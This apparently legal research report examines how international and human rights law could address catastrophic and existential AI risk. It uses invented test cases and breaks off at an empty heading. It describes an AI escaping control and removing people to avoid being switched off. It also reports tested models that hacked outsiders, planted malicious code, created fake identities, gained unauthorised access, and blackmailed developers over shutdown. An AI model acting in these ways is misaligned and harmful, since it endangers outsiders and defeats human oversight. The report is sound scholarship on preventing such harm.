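# Which legal categories fit catastrophic and existential risks from AI

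## The problem, the legal terms and four test cases

Many experts in artificial intelligence (AI) warn that advanced systems could cause the deaths of millions of people, the extinction of humanity or a lasting loss of human control over the systems. Legislators and diplomats wrote almost all existing law with smaller harms in mind. Lawyers who take the warnings seriously have therefore asked how far concepts developed for other problems, such as cross-border pollution, nuclear weapons and mass atrocities, apply to these risks. Each such concept is a legal category, which determines who must obey a rule, what triggers it, how much fault it requires, when it applies and what follows from a breach.

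The main difficulty is timing, because criminal law mostly punishes people for harm they have already done, and civil liability makes them pay for it. After extinction, there would be nobody left to bring a claim, stand trial or hear the case. The usual reply, that fear of punishment makes people take more care in advance, holds only if somebody will be left to punish them. A developer who expects either success or extinction therefore has no reason to fear a court. If a disaster spared most of humanity, the courts would survive, but the claims could still be far larger than any company could pay.

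Law also develops slowly, in response to accidents and disputes. Governments tighten safety rules after a ship sinks or a chemical plant leaks, and judges build precedents from the cases brought to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued there that a reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") cannot work against a disaster that allows no second try. He also warned against relying on institutions that grew out of experience with other kinds of risk.

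Some law applies before any harm occurs. Regulators can refuse licences, judges can issue injunctions (orders to stop doing something), and prosecutors can bring charges for endangerment offences, which cover creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. Arvidsson (2023) concentrates on this kind of prevention in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a law thesis that starts from attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider through the courts. His examples range from a treaty on a single technology to criminal penalties for conduct that raises the risk of extinction. Wilson (2013) concluded in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law* that AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering did not fit neatly into any existing treaty regime, which left each country more or less free to develop them without practical safeguards.

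### Existential and catastrophic harm

Existential harm means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic harm means very large-scale harm from which humanity could recover. The distinction goes back to Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples their lives for good. Existential risks are global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable in this sense.

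Other definitions of existential risk are narrower. Arvidsson counts only premature extinction. Similarly, the definition Congress added to Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code in 2022 covers only human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains what such a definition leaves out. A nuclear war might kill most people and leave the survivors at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Neither outcome is extinction, but both could be about as bad. A permanent loss of control over AI systems belongs with these examples, since people might survive it.

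The wider definition is harder to use in court, partly because permanence is hard to prove. Greaves points out that an observer just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it would last, because some chance of an early collapse always remains. If a legal rule applied only to permanent harm, judges in such a case could not get the proof they needed, so a drafter would have to write the rule around the risk of permanence instead.

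Another reason is that "prospects" and "potential" raise the question of whose idea of a good future counts. *Democratising Risk* argues that much of the field, by defining existential risk as a loss of value to humanity, ties the term to one group's values, which are utilitarian and "techno-utopian" and which most people do not share. A judge asked to rule on humanity's lost prospects would face the same objection.

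A legal definition that followed the philosophers' wording might not cover the disappearance of every living person. Bostrom defined existential risk as a risk to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves accepts that replacing humans with AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. In this report, "human extinction" means the extinction of human beings, even if AI successors survive them.

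Sources disagree about how many deaths make a harm catastrophic. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations (UN) office for disaster risk reduction, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. They concede that the figure is arbitrary and mention a rival proposal of 25%. Arvidsson also adopts the 10% threshold, but cites an earlier suggestion that ten million deaths would be enough. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, so it may or may not have passed the ten-million threshold, while a disaster would have to be roughly a hundred times worse to reach 10%. Legislatures that have put a figure into AI statutes chose far lower ones. In this report, "catastrophic harm" has no fixed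 threshold, but it includes the deaths of several million people.

### The sources of international law and whom they bind

AI systems and the harm they might do cross borders easily, so international law is the natural place to look first. Because there is no world legislature to make that law, lawyers usually take its sources from Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Under that article, the judges apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, and consult earlier judgments and scholars' writings as aids.

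A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. A country that is home to leading AI developers can therefore avoid the duties in an AI treaty by not joining.

A rule of customary international law binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a UN General Assembly resolution with sixteen conclusions by legal experts attached, is a convenient guide to how lawyers establish such a rule. They must show the practice and its acceptance as law separately. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit. No minimum period applies, so a custom about a new technology could in principle form quickly. But only the practice of states, and sometimes of international organisations, generally counts. If every large AI company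 promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, those promises would not create a custom, although they might help a court to interpret what governments were doing. A state can escape a new rule by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. The conclusions leave open how that exception relates to peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

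According to the Peace Palace Library in The Hague, general principles of law apply where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter, and the International Court of Justice has rarely relied on them openly. Under the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions from a UN expert body, a principle exists only if the community of nations recognises it. Most such principles come from national legal systems. A lawyer might argue, for example, that international law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, on anyone who carries on a very dangerous activity. The lawyer would have to show that the principle is common to the world's various legal systems and then that it can be carried over to international law.

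The Commission also accepts that some principles may form within the international system itself. The UAE Mission to the UN objected that these are hard to tell apart from custom, whose two elements are at least clear. The objection matters for AI because states have had little time to build up a practice, so an advocate who cannot prove a custom may be tempted to call the same rule a principle. The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the Commission still kept both kinds of principle when it adopted the conclusions on second reading in April 2026.

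Diplomats also produce a great deal of soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and voluntary commitments that are not legally binding. Soft law can still have legal effects later. A resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, but under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed in 2018, it may be evidence of one or help one develop. It is not always obvious whether a text is binding. In June 2026 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted draft conclusions on non-binding agreements, including one on how to assess whether an agreement is binding.

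Most of these rules apply to states. The main exception is international criminal law, which binds individuals. They can go to prison for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, and holding public office is not always a defence. In April 2026 the International Law Commission voted for a draft article under which officials lose their immunity for official acts when a foreign court tries them for certain international crimes.

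International law rarely applies to companies directly. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and a treaty normally obliges a state to regulate the companies under its authority, which then answer to national law. One of the few exceptions is in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows a company with a contract to mine the deep seabed to be a party before a special international chamber. Nothing comparable exists for companies that train AI systems, so international law applies to them through governments.

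### Five questions for any legal category

The same five questions make it possible to compare concepts as different as a weapons ban and a right to compensation.

1. Whom does it bind? The answer may be states, individuals, companies or some mixture of them.
2. What triggers it? Some rules need a death or damaged property. Others need only a certain level of risk, and under the precautionary principle scientific uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to postpone measures against it.
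3. What fault does it require? Intention is the most demanding standard. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of causing harm without intending it, negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability requires no fault at all.
4. When does it apply? A licensing rule applies before anyone starts, an emergency power during a crisis, and a claim for damages afterwards.
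5. What remedy follows, and in which forum? A right to an order that would stop a training run is worth little if no court has the power to make the order.

Murder is a familiar example. The offence applies to individuals and requires a death, and the prosecution usually has to prove intention. A national criminal court tries the case afterwards and passes sentence. The category changes to attempted murder if nobody dies, and may change to manslaughter if the killing was unintentional.

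Finding a forum is harder in international law than in domestic law. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, and they must have consented to its jurisdiction, whether for the particular case, through a treaty or by a general declaration. While a case is pending, Article 41 of the Court's statute allows it to indicate provisional measures, which are interim steps to protect either side's rights. This power matters for harm that a later judgment could not repair.

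Human rights law offers another route. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI, concedes that in other areas of law it may be hard to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction to test how the precautionary principle applies to AI. It proposes turning to human rights bodies, which already monitor governments, and to the human rights tribunals that already hear complaints.

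### The four test cases

Abstract questions about intention or timing are easier to settle with specific facts. The four cases below are invented, and each later section uses only the one that decides its question.

In the deliberate attack, a private group that wants to kill as many people as possible uses an AI system to make a pathogen. The system supplies knowledge that the members lacked. Their intention is clear, and they act for no government. Bostrom described a similar danger without AI in 2002, a "doomsday virus" in the hands of a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". The case raises the questions of how early the authorities may step in and whether an attempt to kill all of humanity is legally different from an attempt to kill the population of a city.

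In the case of the reckless developer, a company is about to train a system more capable than any before it. Several of its engineers have warned management in writing that the system may escape control, so that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. Management reads the warnings and goes ahead. The system escapes, and millions of people die before anyone stops it. No one at the company wanted anyone to die. Because the harm is catastrophic but not existential, courts, bereaved families and the directors remain, and a lawyer can ask how the law classifies the directors' state of mind and who pays for the harm.

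In the case of the risk that does not materialise, the same company receives the same warnings and makes the same decision to train, but nothing happens. Nobody can find out whether the system was never able to escape or the company was lucky. The first atomic bomb test is a real example. Some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on the best estimate they have when they decide. A judge may find this approach hard to apply. Arvidsson observes that where nobody can quantify the probability of disaster, an outside reviewer such as a court may feel compelled to dismiss the claim as too speculative.

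In the gradual loss of control, banks, armies, ministries and power companies hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems over some years, partly because their rivals are doing so. No single release, escape or training run causes the loss. Every step is lawful, and most look sensible on their own. By the end, people can neither govern the systems nor manage without them. It is hard to say who did this or when it happened. Many people may be no poorer than before. Nobody living through it could be sure that the loss was permanent, for the reason Greaves gives about takeovers in general.

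## How AI ethics and AI safety describe the harm

How people describe a harm affects which law looks relevant. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid cuts off a city's electricity for a week. An AI ethics specialist would ask which districts lost power first, whether the operator could explain the decision, and where residents could complain. These questions lead to equality law and rights of appeal. An AI safety specialist would ask whether the engineers could have regained control and how far the failure could have spread, which leads to the law on dangerous industries.

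People in AI ethics and AI safety have often treated their subjects as separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google to speak openly about AI. Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

### The ethics and rights description

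AI ethics describes AI as harming particular people by violating their rights. For example, a bank's model turns down applicants from one ethnic group, or a welfare office stops somebody's benefits and cannot explain why. Lawyers already have names for most of these wrongs, such as discrimination, breach of privacy and lack of accountability. Dignity is a less definite idea, but reducing people to data points is one way of violating it.

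The widest international agreement of this kind is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO (2021), the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, it calls on everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle to respect human rights, ensure safety and security, and set up data protection. It is soft law. UNESCO's head explained at the time that states apply it at their own level and UNESCO asks them to report on progress (Global Issues, *193 countries adopt the first global agreement*, 2021). According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries to implement it by 2025, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Few of the companies that train the most capable systems are based in those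 regions.

AI4Europe's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is broad enough to include existential harm, since it covers the "known and unknown impacts" of AI on human beings, societies and the environment. But its most relevant provision is only that people should not normally leave "life and death decisions" to AI. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* criticises this provision as too weak, arguing that it should also require human oversight wherever an AI decision may have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The provision is also a poor fit for loss of control, because it applies to people who hand a decision over to a machine, whereas a system that escapes makes decisions that nobody gave it.

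The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), has gone further by producing a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must adopt or keep measures to protect human rights, democratic processes, dignity, equality and privacy when people design, use or retire AI systems. Parties must also provide remedies for violations, manage risks and set up independent oversight.

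These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that the lack of clarity is especially serious because private companies do so much of the development. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations.

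The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. China has not signed.

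If the Convention were in force, it could cover extinction or loss of control. It applies to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and an AI disaster that killed millions of people would plainly meet that test. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that the treaty does not regulate AI technologies as such and creates no new human rights, but parts of the treaty suit such a disaster well. States must take account of how severe and how probable an impact is, and the explanatory report adds duration and reversibility. It also recommends, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Each party must consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it itself judges incompatible with human rights.

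The exemptions are a bigger problem. The Convention does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them in both areas. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that the Convention therefore covers a test from which a dangerous system might escape. But someone would have to decide that the system might be dangerous before running the tests meant to find that out.

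### The safety description

Safety researchers usually describe the harm as an event that may be unlikely but would affect the whole world and leave no chance of recovery. Kasirzadeh sets out the conventional account before criticising it. In this account, a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, is given a harmless goal such as making paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no danger of being switched off, so the system takes what it needs and removes the people who might stop it. It acts without malice and does not target any particular group.

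Low probability matters less in this description because the stakes are so high. A common way to measure risk is to multiply an event's probability by its consequences. By that measure, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. Kasirzadeh points out that "risk" can also mean the unwanted event, its cause or simply its probability. The ambiguity matters when drafting a statute, because a duty to make an escape less likely differs from a duty to limit deaths if one happens.

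When the harm is described this way, training a powerful model starts to resemble a hazardous activity, such as running a nuclear plant or a large dam. The law can impose duties on operators of dangerous facilities before any accident occurs or any victim is identified. Others compare the most capable systems to weapons, which raises the question of who may have them. For sudden disasters, Kasirzadeh favours central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. Such rules would probably exempt a small, cheap model that unfairly rejects job applicants.

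### The diversion critique and the reply

Some critics think this shift of attention is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction helps AI companies, even though it sounds like an accusation against them. The article comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. It begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and responded to the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Most industries have copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played its risks down. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have done something new by pointing to enormous future dangers, which makes today's documented harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control their products.

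His evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter on existential risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

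In legal terms, the accusation is that talk of existential risk shifts AI regulation from binding law to soft law. The sequence of events gives this some support, but Kayser-Bril does not show that politicians would have regulated more if nobody had mentioned extinction. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the story than that they agreed on a plan. Even if warnings about extinction benefit the industry, they may still be true.

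The AI Act fits the critique poorly. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They cover practices such as social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). All of them restrict how people use AI, and none limits a system's capabilities. So legislators in the one jurisdiction that has written such prohibitions into binding law dealt with the harms that the ethics side had documented. Lobbying may still have weakened the rest of the Act.

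The main reply to the critics is that the two kinds of harm share causes and remedies. Kasirzadeh calls the separation "epistemically unsound" because surveillance, manipulation and insecure systems harm people now and may also weaken a society's ability to survive something worse. Some technical remedies also apply to both. Researchers first wanted models whose decisions people could understand, partly so they could find bias, and safety researchers now use similar work on models' inner mechanisms. Legal remedies such as testing before release, documentation, independent audits and a working human override would help a person whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan, and would also make it easier to notice a system that was slipping out of control.

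But the overlap has limits. Discrimination law compares how people in different groups fare, so it is of little use against a disaster that kills everyone alike. A ban on training systems above a set capability level would not help the loan applicant. Regulators also have limited staff and money, and they cannot use Kasirzadeh's argument to decide how to divide these between auditing lenders and inspecting training runs.

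### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential harm. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is the paperclip story. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that are not existential individually but weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. The closest comparison is climate change, where each emission seems minor.

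A thought experiment set in 2040 shows how this could happen. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of this requires superintelligence, and most of the problems involved are ordinary concerns of AI ethics.

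Critics might answer that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, whose effects spread from one region to economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but the world recovered from it, so it gives little reason to expect a collapse to last. The argument is therefore stronger for catastrophic harm than for existential harm. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the theory, limited to catastrophe.

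If the weaker version is right, the ethics and safety descriptions can both apply to the same facts. A data protection authority that stops unlawful surveillance also reduces the risk of a catastrophe, even if that isn't its aim. But its legal powers still depend on the individual breach. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Central oversight of advanced AI development would continue alongside this network.

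The gradual loss of control, in which banks, armies, ministries and power companies hand over more and more decisions to AI, is close to the accumulative route, but it has no triggering event and may not end in collapse. This difference matters to a drafter because a rule that applied only once society broke down might never apply.

Rights law better describes what people lose in this case. The Council of Europe's explanatory report counts individual autonomy as part of dignity, and says autonomy requires people to have control over how AI affects their lives. But the Convention would divide the problem by institution. The ministries would have full duties under it, the banks and power companies would have whatever duties each state had declared, and the armies would be exempt. A citizen could contest a decision that seriously affected her rights, but could hardly lodge a complaint about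 the combined effect of thousands of lawful decisions. The Convention does require states to keep monitoring risks, and the explanatory report tells them to consider effects on society as a whole, but no article requires anyone to measure a country's total dependence on AI.

Licensing dangerous training runs would not solve this either, because the regulator would examine one developer at a time. The financial regulator is the more promising model. An AI regulator of this kind would need a threshold for acting, which Kasirzadeh leaves to later work. One possibility would be to test periodically whether staff can still run an essential service with the AI switched off.

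### Existential risk in human rights terms

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used both descriptions in a speech opening a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. According to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026), he introduced AI as one of several threats to rights that are "unfamiliar, even unprecedented", and made its relationship to human agency a priority for his office. He then said that, like some people inside the industry, he feared advanced AI might be "an existential risk to humanity". He considered a system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

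Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and for independent verification. He also wanted the countries that host AI or supply its components to agree on red lines that no one may cross. In the same passage he raised the effects of AI on employment, democracy and the environment, and complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over the technology. This is hard to reconcile with the diversion critique, because although Türk took the warning from the industry, as Kayser-Bril says politicians do, he used it to demand outside checks on the companies.

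At a summit in New Delhi seven months earlier, Türk had named inequity, bias and discrimination when asked about the biggest human rights risks from AI (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). Even then, he compared careless development to Frankenstein's monster and warned of wars that humans no longer control. His emphasis may have changed partly because of an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His spokesperson cited the incident in Reuters' report on the speech, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

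Reuters noted that Türk did not explain in his speech what kind of existential risk he meant, and his spokesperson spoke of disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Such disruption could be catastrophic, but most of it would not be existential unless it became permanent. Türk also did not say which right was at stake, although the right to life is the obvious candidate, or which government had to protect it. His speech does not create law, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, had disengaged from the council the year before.

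## The duty of states to prevent serious cross-border harm

Under the no-harm rule, international law requires every state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The rule is customary international law, so it binds the countries where leading AI developers are based even if they join no AI treaty. A state can break the rule before anyone suffers harm. Most of the cases concern pollution, so a lawyer who wanted to use the rule against dangerous AI development would have to show that it covers more than the environment.

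### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinion

The rule comes from a dispute about a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such damage across a border. The damage had to be serious, and the evidence had to be clear and convincing.

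The International Court of Justice held more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors had died. The Court did not find out who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them, since it kept a close watch on the strait, and that it should have warned approaching ships.

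In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court recognised that the duty to prevent environmental harm also covers areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, it added that a state must assess the likely impact of such a project before allowing it.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (23 July 2025) now gives the fullest account of the rule. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts treat them as strong evidence of what the law is. The court found that the duty extends to harm from a global process with many causes, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct cross-border harm, like the fumes from Trail.

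### What the duty requires

The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), calls this a crucial clarification. Earlier judgments had seemed to suggest that a state that skipped the required precautions breached the duty only if damage followed. Now a state can be in breach simply because its measures do not match the risk, and proof of damage matters only for compensation.

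The Court considers probability and severity together when deciding whether a risk is significant. The International Law Commission's articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) take the same approach. They cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is only significant. A small chance that an AI system kills millions of people could therefore trigger the duty, although neither the Court nor the articles give a figure for how small the chance may be.

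The standard of care is due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. The Court expects more as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase, and it expects more of rich and technically advanced states. Most countries that host leading AI developers are both, so they could hardly argue that they lacked the means.

In practice, a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement that cover both public and private operators. It must also seek scientific information about how probable and how serious the harm is. New knowledge can raise the standard a state must meet. A state may be excused if it lacks the resources to obtain or use such information, but not if it simply prefers not to know. The Court also treated precaution as part of due diligence.

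Non-binding standards also help define what this duty requires, so soft law on AI could have legal effect. If most governments endorsed a recommended safety test, a court could ask why one government had not required it. States must also assess dangerous projects in advance and, where necessary, notify and consult other states. For AI, this might mean an independent safety assessment before a large training run and a warning to other governments if the results were bad.

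The Court held that many small contributions can together create a significant risk, even if each is harmless by itself and each state's share is hard to identify. A state therefore has to consider the combined effect of the activities it allows.

### Whether the duty extends to AI

All of this concerns the environment, and the Court tied its strict standard to facts about the climate. It called the risk "indisputably established", citing the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is. Even if the duty applied to AI, a court might therefore demand less of states than it does for greenhouse gases, or might give more weight to the severity of the harm because the probability is uncertain.

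The International Law Commission's articles are wider in one way, since they cover harm to "persons, property or the environment". Mass deaths abroad would qualify. But the articles apply only where an activity causes harm through its "physical consequences". According to the commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality and not from an intervening policy decision. In the commentary's example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the danger that a government uses the weapons in a war.

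An AI system that escapes from its developer is hard to place in this scheme. It resembles the accidental explosion because nobody decides to attack anyone, but the danger comes from what the software does, possibly on computers in other countries, rather than from the physical properties of the data centre where it was made. A country that suffered harm would reply that software runs on physical machines, and that a failed power grid or a spreading pathogen is a physical consequence in any ordinary sense. This seems the better reading where the system itself causes the deaths. It is much weaker where a person deliberately misuses the system, because that looks more like using the stockpile in a war.

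The Commission added the physical test to keep its project manageable, mainly by leaving out harm from monetary and social policies. The test therefore limits the articles but not necessarily customary law. The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the UN General Assembly merely took note of them. He was the Commission's special rapporteur, or lead drafter, when it finished them. But a lawyer who argues that customary law is wider than the articles needs evidence from outside them.

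*Corfu Channel* offers another basis for a duty that covers AI, because the case concerned mines rather than pollution and the judgment contains no physical test. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, explains that the Court deduced the climate duty from older and more general obligations, including the one in *Corfu Channel*. Judges could in principle deduce a duty about AI in the same way, but they would have to accept the limits of the *Corfu Channel* rule. It applies only to a state that acts "knowingly", and only to acts that violate other states' rights. The second condition should be easy to meet if a system kills people or disables essential services abroad.

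Supporters of this approach also argue that new technology rarely needs new law. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* describes international law as technology neutral, and points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the rules on the use of force to all weapons, regardless of technology. It also suggests that standards of due diligence could show what states and companies must do to prevent harm from AI. The argument works well for rules known to be general, but it cannot settle whether the no-harm rule is one of them. A rule about pollution, for example, could apply to old and new factories alike and still cover only pollution.

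The main objection is that custom depends on what states do and accept as law. No government appears to have accused another of breaking the no-harm rule by letting a company train a dangerous model, or to have notified its neighbours of a training run because it thought the rule required it. Legal writers have tried to extend the duty to related subjects. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a page from a NATO-accredited centre on cyber defence, notes that the duty is mostly applied to the environment but also matters in water law and space law. *Duties Owed*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes applying it to low-intensity, state-sponsored cyber attacks. Such proposals may influence judges, but they are not state practice.

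Even recent efforts to develop the rule have been limited to the environment. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a long-established association of international lawyers, followed the climate opinion by about a month. The resolution, for which Brunnée was one of two rapporteurs, sets out prevention, due diligence, impact assessment and notification in detail. But it defines the environment by natural elements such as air, water and soil, and covers only places like the high seas and the atmosphere above them.

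If judges may deduce a specific duty from a general one, they could extend the duty to AI without separate practice for each technology. Without practice, however, they would have little basis for deciding what the duty requires. For climate change, the Court could look to three treaties and decades of meetings to decide what a careful state does. Mayer finds that it still gave no clear method for deciding whether a state has complied. He suggests that a court could look at several indications together, such as whether a government carries out assessments and acts consistently with its own targets. For AI, a court could similarly look at whether a government has any law on dangerous training runs, enforces that law, and follows the safety policies it has announced.

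### What governments know

The question of knowledge was contentious during the drafting of the 2001 articles. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then special rapporteur, proposed that a state should have duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the dangerous activity. According to Pemmaraju, the issue arose partly from the gas disaster at Bhopal, in India, where a US-based company controlled the chemical plant. Barbosa later proposed that a state should be presumed to know unless the evidence showed otherwise. Developing countries found this presumption unfair because they often could not assess risks that foreign companies managed.

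The final articles use a more objective test. A risk exists if a "properly informed observer" knew or should have known of it, even if the people in charge underestimated it. States are not responsible for unforeseeable harm, but they have a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous. The articles can also cover an activity that seemed safe at first, once scientists discover a weakness. This suits AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

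Governments now have some direct evidence that AI models can act against outsiders without being told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 actions against outsiders. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to deceive people. The testers had connected the models to the internet and switched off their cyber safeguards, but had not told them to attack outsiders.

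In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Axios had reported in August that the testers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought its targets were fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones, although its actions reached real outsiders either way.

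AISI found no harm from the incident. In August it had cautioned that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But that month it also warned of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* quotes AISI's warning that such behaviour "could become more common" as models improve. After publishing this warning, a government could not easily call a later, more serious incident of the same kind unforeseeable.

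The developers have given governments notice as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside contractor mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic later searched its records for more cases and counted four such incidents, excluding AISI's, and no others of similar or greater severity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed a public warning about existential risk. A government has reason to investigate even if it suspects, as some critics do, that the companies exaggerate for commercial reasons. Due diligence requires it to look for the relevant information.

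This evidence shows that some models attack real outsiders without being instructed to, and that their makers consider much worse outcomes possible. It does not prove that a system could escape human control and kill millions of people. It probably falls short of the knowledge that *Corfu Channel* requires, because Albania knew about a particular minefield, but it is a stronger basis for a duty to investigate and regulate. The evidence is clearest for Britain, whose own institute ran the tests, but any government can read what AISI and the companies have published.

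### State responsibility for private developers

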